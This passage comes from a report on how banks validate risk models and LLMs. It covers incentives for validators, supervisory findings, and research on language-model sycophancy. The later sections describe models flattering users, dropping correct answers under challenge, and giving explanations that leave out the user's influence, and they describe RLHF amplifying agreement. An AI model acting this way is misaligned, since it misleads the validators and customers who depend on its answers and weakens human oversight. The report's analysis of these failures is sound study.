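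The reviewers most clearly lacked influence. They did not work for the traders, and they identified a real weakness and wrote it down, but their objection did not delay the model at all. Their competence, or at least their thoroughness, also fell short, because the missing tests could have revealed a specific error where the reviewers had only a general worry about spreadsheets. Incentives were poor inside the office itself, where some risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge its practices. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the role while the traders built up the positions.

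### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, while customers could withdraw their deposits at any time. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

The bank estimated how a rise in interest rates would affect the value of its assets minus its debts. The result depends on how long customers will keep their deposits, which the bank has to assume because nobody knows in advance. Low-interest deposits that stay for years become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds.

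The assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion, deposits of $90 billion and capital of $10 billion. As a rule of thumb, when interest rates rise by one percentage point, an asset or a debt loses about 1% of its value for each year of its duration (roughly, the average time until payment).

| | Deposits last 2 years | Deposits last 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on assets with a duration of 5 years | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
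| Offset from deposits | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Net loss | $3.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Share of capital | 32% | 14% |

The bank has the same bonds and customers in both columns. If its limit were 20% of capital, changing the assumption alone would bring it back within the limit.

Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its internal limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it began assuming that its deposits would last longer, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. In its review of the bank's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the change poorly supported. The deposits were recent, the bank had little history to draw on, its customers were unusual, and customers tend to withdraw deposits sooner when rates rise.

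The first problem was incentives. The bank could have reduced its risk by selling bonds or buying protection against higher rates, but either would probably have lowered its earnings, while changing the assumption would not. The Federal Reserve found that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and not on measures of risk. Challengers also lacked influence, because for about eight months of 2022 the bank had no permanent chief risk officer, the executive who should have been best placed to block the change. A lack of competence is a weaker explanation, because the bank had studied its deposits with a consultant's help, and a competent analyst could have listed the reasons to doubt the new figure.

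Tahyar notes in *Good Intentions — Bad Results* that on 15 November 2022 supervisors formally told the bank to correct deficiencies in its interest-rate simulations. This outside challenge came late, seven months after the change and less than four months before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve concluded that even when its supervisors identified problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

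The reasons for the delay are still disputed. In its review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach to supervision. A bankregblog post, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called such conclusions the review's most interesting but also its "most nebulous". According to Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, the Federal Reserve's inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff. The inspector general blamed the looser rules only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

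At both banks, a risk measure had exceeded a limit and a change to the model brought it down. The people who benefited from the lower number had little reason to question it. JPMorgan introduced a new model, which needed formal approval, while Silicon Valley Bank changed one assumption in an existing model, which is easier to do without anyone outside the team noticing. A team can change an LLM's answers even more easily, by rewording its standing instructions. If the model is sycophantic, a user may get a lower estimate just by saying they hope for one.

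### What UK supervisors have found about AI

On 20 and 22 October 2025, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) met chief risk officers from 21 firms to discuss AI and machine learning models (PRA, 2025). It had already reviewed how banks were governing them. The slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), mix observations about firms with the PRA's own thinking and do not give the number of firms behind each observation. They are therefore more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how common those problems are.

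Some banks did not follow their own rules for ranking models by risk. For example, a bank might list some AI models as low complexity even though its policy required a rating of at least medium for all of them. Banks usually give simpler models lighter validation, so if a bank rates a complex model too low, nobody may examine it closely.

The PRA was also sceptical of popular tools for explaining AI models, which it said are "likely to mislead" about how a model behaves. These tools estimate how much each input, such as income or age, contributed to a prediction. They assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. People with higher incomes also tend to spend more, for example, so a tool can credit spending with income's contribution. PRA researchers Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino tested three such tools on four types of model, using data for which they knew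 the true ranking of the inputs. In some combinations of tool and model, the input that should have ranked 35th was ranked second.

This is an unusual competence problem. A validator who relies on such a tool may get a plausible, quantified explanation that is wrong, and may stop looking. An LLM that explains its own answer creates a similar danger.

The PRA was also concerned that developers and validators often test models on clean, carefully prepared data, while real data are messy, change over time and sometimes come from people trying to fool the model. Setting aside part of the data for testing does not solve this, because that part comes from the same sample as the rest. Test results can therefore be too optimistic even for a model that cannot recognise a test.

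The PRA also considered that banks were not monitoring AI models often enough. It suggested that a check every six months might be too infrequent for a model that keeps adjusting itself, and that banks should:

- set measurable triggers for validating a model again;
- keep track of small changes that add up to a large one; and
- have an approved replacement ready in case performance suddenly collapses.

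The triggers would give validators more influence. If a bank has agreed in advance that an error rate above 5% requires a new validation, the validator does not have to persuade the bank to do one after the model has become profitable.

Firms gave their own views at three further roundtables in late 2025, which the Bank of England summarised in February 2026. Several participants said the traditional approach to validation could not continue in its current form as generative and agentic AI spread. It relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which they considered untenable for increasingly complex models. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. Participants also said risk departments were cautious about AI, partly because they lacked expertise and partly because they wanted to be able to show they had met supervisors'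 expectations. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was necessary.

These statements come from firms that want to adopt AI and find validation slow, so they are weak evidence that validation is impossible. But the PRA's doubts about explanation tools support part of the argument. If nobody can reliably explain how a model works internally, validators have to depend on how it behaves in tests, and the PRA had just warned that banks' tests were often unrealistic. The change the firms propose will help only if the tests improve too.

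Supervisors have also grown doubtful about relying on a human to check AI outputs, which some banks do instead of validation. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered overall accountability more important than human checks. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables had also said that agentic AI cast doubt on such checks.

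The most recent findings come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. In April 2026 it published findings from its contact with about 140 firms during 2025. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own approach to risk. In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn partly from supervision and partly from programmes in which firms test AI with the regulator's support.

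Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA had detected AI failings at more than 200 companies and was ready to act. That number covers AI use in general, so it cannot be compared with the ECB's findings on validation. Lawyers also have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent, since they advise firms on it.

### Has challenge become paperwork?

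Some critics think supervisors have made challenge worse by demanding proof of it. Tahyar, who leads Davis Polk's financial institutions practice, argues that supervision after the financial crisis drifted from financial risks towards process. Supervisory staff insisted that banks keep logs of "effective challenge", and the minutes of banks' management meetings were sometimes almost transcripts. She believes this created an appearance of action and distracted banks and supervisors from real dangers, above all the rise in interest rates in 2022.

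Tahyar relies partly on conversations with bankers and on confidential documents from her practice, so outsiders cannot check how typical her examples are. She acknowledges this and invites the agencies to prove her wrong by publishing anonymous totals of the warnings they gave about interest-rate risk. Her clients would also benefit from lighter demands. Still, the incentive she describes is real. Keeping a log of challenges encourages validators to ask many questions, and the easiest to ask are those nobody minds answering. A validator could log many queries about formatting without ever disputing an important assumption.

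The ECB's review offers some support for her view. Where the rules were specific, as in the calculation of default rates, the ECB more often told banks to change what they did. Where banks were free to design their own approach, it often told them to document, analyse and justify their choices better. Supervisors seem to ask for paperwork when they have no standard for judging a choice wrong. Few such standards exist for LLMs, so their validation could easily lead to requests for paperwork too.

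Records matter because a validator's influence is very hard to check without them. An examiner can look up a validator's qualifications and find out who sets their pay, but can learn whether anyone listens to them only from what happened after they objected. JPMorgan's reviewers had written down their concern about spreadsheets and a plan to address it, so the task force could establish that nobody had followed up. At Silicon Valley Bank, a short note recording who approved the new deposit assumption, on what evidence and over whose objections, would have given examiners a reason to act in the spring of 2022.

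Tahyar quotes Randal Quarles, a former Vice Chair for Supervision at the Federal Reserve, who wants supervisors' judgements to rest on evidence that others can replicate. Validators could reasonably meet the same standard without transcribing meetings, by keeping a short list of the faults they found, what they asked for, what changed and how long it took. This list would be more useful than a log of questions, which shows only that a conversation took place. The US agencies suggested something close to such a list in 2011.

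With an LLM, the record also needs the exact wording of each test, so a colleague can see whether the validator suggested the answer.

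## Do validators have the incentive and the skill to find faults?

Validators often have weak incentives to object to a model, and many lack some of the skills needed to test an LLM. A validator who delays a launch immediately faces extra work and annoyed colleagues. If they approve a bad model, it may fail years later or never, and someone else may take the blame. An experiment with pollution auditors in India shows that better incentives can make inspectors much more honest. Skill takes longer to build, and even skilled people become inattentive when they watch a system that rarely fails.

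### Collusion without a bribe

The economist Jean Tirole analysed the incentive problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner employs an agent to do the work and a monitor to watch the agent. Tirole called the monitor a supervisor, but this report uses "monitor" to avoid confusion with bank supervisors. Output depends on the agent's effort and on how easy the conditions are, and only the agent always knows the conditions. When they are easy, the agent can pretend they are hard and satisfy the owner with little effort. The monitor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions. The monitor can hide this proof but cannot forge it, so the agent has a reason to offer the monitor something to stay silent.

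Tirole showed that the owner should expect such deals whenever they are profitable, and should set rewards to make them unprofitable. The monitor must earn at least as much from revealing the proof as the agent would pay to hide it. The owner can lower this cost by reducing what the agent gains from hiding the proof, but that usually means weaker rewards for good work.

In a bank, senior managers take the owner's place, the developer is the agent and the validator is the monitor. A developer can reward a lenient validator without paying them, by praising them to their manager or offering them a job on a better-paid team.

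A monitor can also agree in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the owner can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Testing an LLM is seldom cheap, because someone has to read the answers. Skipping a test is also a safer way for a validator to do a colleague a favor than hiding a result, because there is no result to hide.

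*On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) reaches a more reassuring result for a monitor who watches the agent's effort. Collusion costs the owner nothing extra if the monitor's report is "hard" information, which the monitor can withhold but not fake. An error in a scorecard is close to hard information because anyone can reproduce it. An LLM's bad answer is softer because the developer can call it an unlucky draw or blame the prompt's wording, so the validator needs saved prompts and repeated runs to support an objection.

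### When approval pays

A validator can end up too lenient without any deal, just by weighing the personal consequences. Suppose they object to a model only if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the model fails, *q* is the chance that the validator gets the blame if it does, *L* is the pay and reputation the validator would then lose, and *c* is what the validator loses by objecting. Let *L* be 100 and *c* be 2, in the same units.

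| Situation | *p* | *q* | Expected penalty for approving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame is unlikely | 5% | 20% | 1.0 | Approve |
| Blame is more likely | 5% | 50% | 2.5 | Object |
| Blame is more likely, but the validator thinks failure is less likely | 3% | 50% | 1.5 | Approve |

In the first row, the validator believes the model has a one in twenty chance of failing and approves it anyway. A *q* of 20% is plausible because, when a model fails, its validator may have changed jobs, a committee may have shared the decision, and managers may blame a recession. Raising *q* to 50% would reverse the decision, as would cutting *c* to below 1, which is roughly what senior managers do when they back validators who object.

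The formula leaves out conscience and professional pride, which lead many people to object even when they gain nothing by it, but a bank shouldn't have to depend on those motives.

In the last row, the model is as risky as before and only the validator's estimate has changed. An LLM can bring this about by giving reassuring answers. At a *q* of 50%, the validator objects if *p* is above 4%. Say they start at 5%, then ask the LLM whether its analysis of a difficult loan file is sound, and it answers that it is. The validator assumes that a reliable LLM would give this answer 90% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the LLM is faulty is now

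(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 2.8%

This is below 4%, so the validator approves. But if a faulty LLM would also have reassured them 90% of the time, the answer gave no evidence about whether the LLM is faulty, and *p* should have stayed at 5%. A stronger incentive does not correct this mistake. To avoid it, the validator has to know that the LLM tends to agree with people, and a validator who would prefer to approve has little reason to find out.

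### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that incentives change what inspectors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

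Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
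- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit in 29% of cases, often just below it. The new rules cut false passes by 80%, to roughly 6%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. These firms therefore already knew how to measure pollution properly but had lacked a reason to do it. Plants also reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

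Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect, though they had some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argued that the parts depend on one another. For example, back-checks alone give weak incentives if plants can still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency continue to win business.

A bank's validators have one advantage over the old auditors, which is that they draw a salary and a trading desk that dislikes their report cannot hire a cheaper validator. But the bank that pays them also profits from the model, and the desk's managers may have a say in which validators get promoted.

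Back-checks would probably transfer best. A second validator could repeat a random fifth of all reviews without seeing the first report. A validator who goes easy on one model would have a 20% chance of a back-check, but one who goes easy on ten would have an 89% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With an LLM, whose answers depend on how prompts are worded, the second validator would need to rerun the original prompts as well as write new ones.

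### How banks under-report their own risk

Researchers have repeatedly found that the models banks use to calculate capital requirements understate risk despite validation and supervision, especially at banks that are short of capital.

German banks moved their loans to model-based rules in stages from 2007, so during the transition a bank's estimate of a firm's probability of default affected the capital it needed for some loans but not for others. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared estimates for the same firm in the same year and found that they were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital. They roughly calculated that banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the loans under model-based rules if the requirement had reflected actual default rates.

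The same banks charged higher interest on the loans under model-based rules, which suggests that their lenders knew about risk that the official estimates left out. A validator could have made this comparison with the bank's own data. However, the banks may not have falsified any numbers. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new rules, its estimate of the borrower's risk did not change significantly. The gap between estimates and defaults was larger for loans that the bank made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a stake in it.

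*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the risk estimates that fifteen banks in the US reported for loans made jointly by several banks, so differences between the estimates could not come from the borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The gap in the estimated probability of default was as large as one percentage point, which for a typical loan could change risk-weighted assets by 33%. The link to capital was concentrated in loans to private companies, where a bank has more room for judgement. It remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so a general lack of caution at low-capital banks is unlikely to explain it.

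Trading risk offers a more direct test, because the losses follow quickly. If a bank calculates its value at risk at the 99% level, its trading losses should exceed that figure on about one day in a hundred, or 0.63 days in a quarter with 63 trading days. This holds for risky and cautious banks alike, provided they estimate their risk honestly. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from large banks in the US, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. Losses exceeded value at risk on an average of 0.54 days a quarter. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more such days in the following quarter.

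Begley and colleagues describe a trade-off much like the validator's. A bank that under-reports its risk saves capital now but may face a penalty later if caught. Regulators raise a bank's capital requirement once it has more than four breaches in a year. Banks just past this threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues take this as evidence of deliberate under-reporting, because banks past the threshold had less left to lose, while their models' quality was unlikely to change abruptly at the fifth breach.

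The penalties may also be too weak. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) used data on changes to banks' risk models and found that actual penalties gave banks little incentive to improve their models and did not deter misreporting. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) found that banks with less capital tend to choose less conservative methods of estimating risk. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk but had more of it. Each such choice may be defensible by itself, which makes it hard for a validator to object.

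None of these researchers observed validators at work, so their results cannot show whether validators missed the bias, kept quiet about it, or objected and were overruled. An LLM that drafts credit memos does not set capital requirements, but the team that promised savings from it has its own reasons to want a good result.

### Skills for testing a language model

Validating an LLM takes more than the statistics and some knowledge of lending needed to validate a scorecard. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (Breeden, 2025) emphasizes how the model handles unusual and hostile requests. Breeden, who runs an analytics company and heads an association of model risk managers, advises testing the system exactly as customers will use it. Having the LLM reason step by step during a test, so that the validator can follow its logic, changes the answers.

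Breeden also warns against relying on an LLM's explanations of its own outputs. When a validator asks why it called a borrower high risk, the LLM treats the question as a new prompt and generates a new answer, which explains no more than the first. A validator who knows little about LLMs may mistake this answer for a record of how the model reached its decision.

Judging free text also takes legal and commercial knowledge, for example to decide whether a reply to a customer about an overdraft is accurate and lawful. Breeden wants validators to turn the rules into specific statements that should be true of every acceptable message, instead of asking whether a message is "ethical".

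Validators must also word their prompts without suggesting the answer. Survey researchers learn to avoid leading questions, but bank validators had no reason to learn this when they tested scorecards.

### What banks report about skills and staffing

ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, surveyed model risk staff shortly before SR 26-2 appeared. At 89% of institutions, the model risk team reported to an independent control group, such as the risk department. But only 54% of respondents thought their institution understood very well or extremely well why that independence matters. The teams' standing may also be declining, because the share that reported to a chief risk officer or deputy fell from 61% to 54% in a year.

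Banks of all sizes told ProSight that they had too few staff. As barriers to expanding validation, 69% cited cost and 55% cited talent. Risk.net found similar pressure on resources in its study of 44 banks. *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026) reports that model risk teams are taking on more AI work with no increase in resources.

European banks report similar problems. Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, and found that skills shortages were among the main challenges with AI, along with explaining models and finding good data. About 60% of the banks had added processes for AI, up from 40% in 2023, but only 29% considered their frameworks fully adequate for it. The skills gap extends beyond LLMs, since only 40% of respondents had dedicated staff with the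 expertise to validate models that detect financial crime.

The people who build AI systems often know too little about the business that will use them. Senior model risk managers from ten UK banks and building societies, brought together by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), complained that many AI teams and vendors came from outside banking and did not know its processes or compliance rules. A validator who knows the business can therefore find faults that the developers would miss, even without knowing much about neural networks.

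All these figures come from banks' own staff, who may exaggerate shortages to get bigger budgets or play down weaknesses in their own work. ProSight's figures on what banks do with AI are therefore more informative. In 2026, 59% of respondents kept AI systems in a separate inventory from other models, up from 14% a year earlier. Of those who classified AI systems as models, 87% validated them at least sometimes, but 42% of respondents said they never validated systems in a separate AI inventory.

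A separate inventory can be sensible for tracking new technology, but it also lets a bank avoid findings by skipping the review, however skilled and honest its validators are. This is close to the agreement not to look that Bac and Kucuksenel described. Oliver Wyman's participants openly discussed the incentive to declassify models to reduce the burden of controls.

### People who watch reliable machines

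Most banks rely on people to catch an LLM's mistakes as they happen. In ProSight's survey, 71% used human review to control AI, while only 10% measured how often it makes things up. Breeden considers this reliance misplaced, because psychologists have found several ways in which attention fails:

- People who watch for rare errors detect fewer of them as time passes. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement and have studied it in air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance.
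- People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Breeden cites studies of airport baggage screeners and of inspectors who checked parts for nuclear weapons.
- People come to trust a system that is usually right and stop checking it, which is known as automation bias. It has led doctors to accept wrong recommendations and drivers to take their attention off the road.

Many of these studies involved scanning images or objects, and a credit officer with one loan summary and plenty of time may do better. But errors can also be harder to spot at a bank, because a wrong figure in a fluent summary doesn't look wrong, and the reviewer has to open the loan file to catch it.

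Some of the trust is reasonable, since a run of correct answers is evidence of quality, but the evidence is weaker than it feels. If an LLM makes an error in 1% of its summaries, a reviewer has about a 5% chance of reading 300 in a row without finding an error (0.99³⁰⁰). After 300 clean summaries, the reviewer is probably reading quickly and can barely rule out an error rate of 1%, which would mean ten errors a day at a bank that produces 1,000 summaries a day.

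A bank could slip summaries with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers would then see errors often enough to expect them, and the bank would learn how effective their review is. Breeden's own solution is to have a second AI system pick out doubtful messages for people to check, which works only if that system does not miss the same errors as the first.

### Must a validator choose between independence and knowledge?

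Independence and competence can conflict, because the people who understand a system best are often those who built it. The ECB saw the result in counterparty credit risk, where developers ran most of the tests and validators often failed to challenge them. Centralisation could make this problem worse for AI. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that at 25% of the European banks it surveyed, one central team develops generative and agentic AI applications from start to finish. If nearly all of a bank's experts work on that team, few people outside it will have the skill to challenge its work.

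The bank's developers, however, know less about an LLM than they would about a model they had built themselves. An outside company trained the network, and the bank's team wrote the instructions, chose the documents and connected the software. They know why they worded an instruction a certain way and which failures they have already patched, and a validator should ask them. But they cannot explain how the network reaches its answers any better than the validator can. Both have to learn about it by testing, and building a system does not make anyone better at designing tests that could expose its faults.

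A validator can rely on the developers for facts about the system and still choose the tests independently. If the developers also supply the test questions, the validator will mostly find faults the developers already know about.

### What banks could change, and what it would cost

Higher penalties would make approval less attractive, but they can easily go too far. In the earlier example, if *L* rose from 100 to 1,000 and *q* stayed at 50%, the validator would object to any model with more than a 0.4% chance of failure, and few useful models are that safe. Bonuses for each fault found would lead validators to report trivial ones. The Gujarat bonus rewarded accuracy, which worked because someone else had measured the same chimney. Banks would need back-checks before they could pay for accuracy, and they would have to reward a review that correctly finds nothing as much as one that stops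 a launch.

Reporting lines are easier to change, but most banks already separate them. Keeping business managers out of decisions on validators' pay and promotion might help more. Disclosing more to supervisors would raise *q*, but managers would have a reason to commission fewer tests if every bad result could lead a supervisor to restrict a model.

Rotation prevents validators from growing too close to a team, but Gujarat's auditors already faced a three-year limit under the old rules, and their false reports were still common. Rotation also loses validators' knowledge of a system, which matters more when the system takes months to learn. Moving experienced developers into validation would add the missing skills, but developers who expect to return to their old team may review its work leniently. A bank could bar them from reviewing anything they helped build and from rejoining their old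 team for a year or two, though fewer would then volunteer.

Outside reviewers can supply skills that a bank lacks. But if the bank chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them, it recreates the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A shared industry fund could avoid this by paying reviewers and assigning them at random. But banks would have to show confidential loan files to reviewers who may know little about their business. And when the LLM belongs to a vendor, an outside reviewer may see no more of it than the bank does.

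Random back-checks within the bank avoid most of these problems, but repeating a fifth of all reviews takes time that validation teams don't have. Some of that time could come from reviewing simpler models less often. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, Risk.net reports complaints that banks spend scarce resources validating models of limited importance. Because SR 26-2 no longer sets a fixed interval for reviews, US banks can move some of those hours to back-checks of the LLMs that could do the most harm.

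## Do language models mirror the views of the person reviewing them?

Language models often mirror a reviewer's views, but how much depends on what the reviewer tells them. Recent models usually keep a correct answer when a user merely disputes it. Information about what the user already believes sways them more, and in a 2026 test on company accounts it cut most models' accuracy by more than a third. The models' explanations often omit this influence, so a validator cannot rule it out by asking the model.

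### How training can reward agreement

Researchers measured sycophancy before they could explain it. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote short biographies of imaginary users with opinions on politics, philosophy or AI research. Each user then asked the model a question with two possible answers. A model that ignored the biographies would have agreed with users about half the time. The models agreed more often than that, and larger models did so more than smaller ones.

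Many researchers blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which people compare alternative answers. The developer uses these comparisons, called preference data, to train a separate preference model that predicts which answer raters will pick. The preference model gives each answer a score *r*, called the reward, and the predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

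1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 56% of the time. The preference model learns to score it about 0.24 higher, because ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24.

Finally, the developer trains the LLM to earn high rewards, with a penalty of size β for departing from its earlier behaviour. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.24/β). An LLM that used to agree half the time would now agree 92% of the time if β is 0.1, and 62% of the time if β is 0.5. Raters' slight preference for agreement can therefore become a strong tendency to agree in the LLM. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this mechanism, in which the preference model learns the rule of thumb that "agreement is good".

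In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, scoring each pair on 23 features such as truthfulness and politeness. A match with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though no single feature changed the chance that they preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

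They then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer almost half the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, so their position was much like that of a validator judging an answer outside their own field.

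The last step, from reward to behaviour, has weaker support. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 on these rewards. But when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two forms decreased. The model was also sycophantic before RLHF began, so RLHF cannot have been the only cause.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. After this earlier stage, the models already had at least 92% of their sycophancy after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by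 an average of 4.2 percentage points. The earlier stage also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

This is good evidence about these three models, but it doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause of flattery. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, many of the example answers came from larger models that had been trained on preferences. The small models may have learned to agree with people from those answers. A bank therefore can't rely on a vendor's claim to have fixed its ratings as proof that the model no longer flatters people.

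### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and endorsing harmful decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

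The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and launched the update anyway. Much like JPMorgan's model reviewers in 2012, the testers had a vague worry that turned out to be right, while the organisation had encouraging numbers. The user trial was also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery will report that they like the model.

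### What can go wrong in a validation interview

A validator can question an LLM about its answers, which nobody could do with a scorecard. Sycophancy can distort such an interview in different ways as it goes on:

| Stage | What the validator might say | What a sycophantic model does | Resulting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening question | "This borrower looks high risk to me. How would you rate them?" | Adopts the view | The validator counts their own opinion as the model's |
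| Follow-up | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Abandons a right answer | The validator records an error that customers would not have seen |
| Closing comments | "I wrote this assessment of your answers. Is it fair?" | Praises the assessment | Gaps in the assessment remain |

Sharma and colleagues found all three behaviours in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer and added that they were "really not sure". Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. These models date from 2023 and the rates have changed a great deal since, but the behaviours are still a useful guide to what a validator should look for.

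The opening question probably matters most, because a validator who states a view there never sees the answer the model would have given otherwise. The view also stays in the context and can influence everything that follows. If the model changes its answer after later pushback, the validator can at least see both answers.

Pushback can still distort an error count. Suppose a validator checks 100 loan summaries, of which 90 are right, and asks "Are you sure?" after each one. The model retracts 8 of the 10 wrong summaries, but also 27 of the 90 right ones. A validator who counts every retraction as an error will report an error rate of 35% instead of 10%, and 27 of the 35 reported errors will be correct summaries. This harms the bank too, because the developer will waste time on faults that do not exist and may take the validator's next finding less seriously.

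Praise at the end affects the test results least, because they are complete by then. But it can make a weak assessment look as if it has been checked a second time, especially if the validator tells a committee that the LLM described it as fair.

### What happens under pushback

The best-known test of how models respond to pushback is SycEval, which Aaron Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. *FIGS* (2026) describes the four levels of challenge. The first only contradicted the answer. The second added a claim of expertise to the contradiction, the third added a justification to both, and the fourth added an invented citation to all three.

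SycEval found that models showed sycophancy in 58% of cases. *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15%. Three quarters of what the study counted as sycophancy therefore made the answers better. *FIGS* criticises SycEval for combining in one rate a model that yields to pressure without a valid argument and one that corrects itself after a valid challenge.

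The 15% is the more relevant number for a validator. Challenges with an invented citation caused the most changes from right to wrong, so a validator who miscites a regulation from memory could do more damage than one who simply disagrees. Once a model had changed its answer to agree with the user, it kept agreeing in 78.5% of later exchanges, which is a good reason to start a new conversation for each test.

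Small models do worse. When Yang and colleagues ran a version of SycEval on the final releases of their three models, the models changed 43% to 68% of their right answers to wrong ones after being challenged. On Perez and colleagues' questions, the same models sided with the user 92% to 94% of the time. A bank that picks a small model because it is cheap and runs on the bank's own computers may be choosing a more sycophantic one.

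### What happens when the model knows the user's preferences

SycEval and the questions from 2022 bear little resemblance to a bank's daily work. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on finance, using two sets of questions. In FinanceBench, the model receives extracts from companies' annual and quarterly reports and must give a figure or a conclusion. In Finance Agent, it must find the documents itself with software tools.

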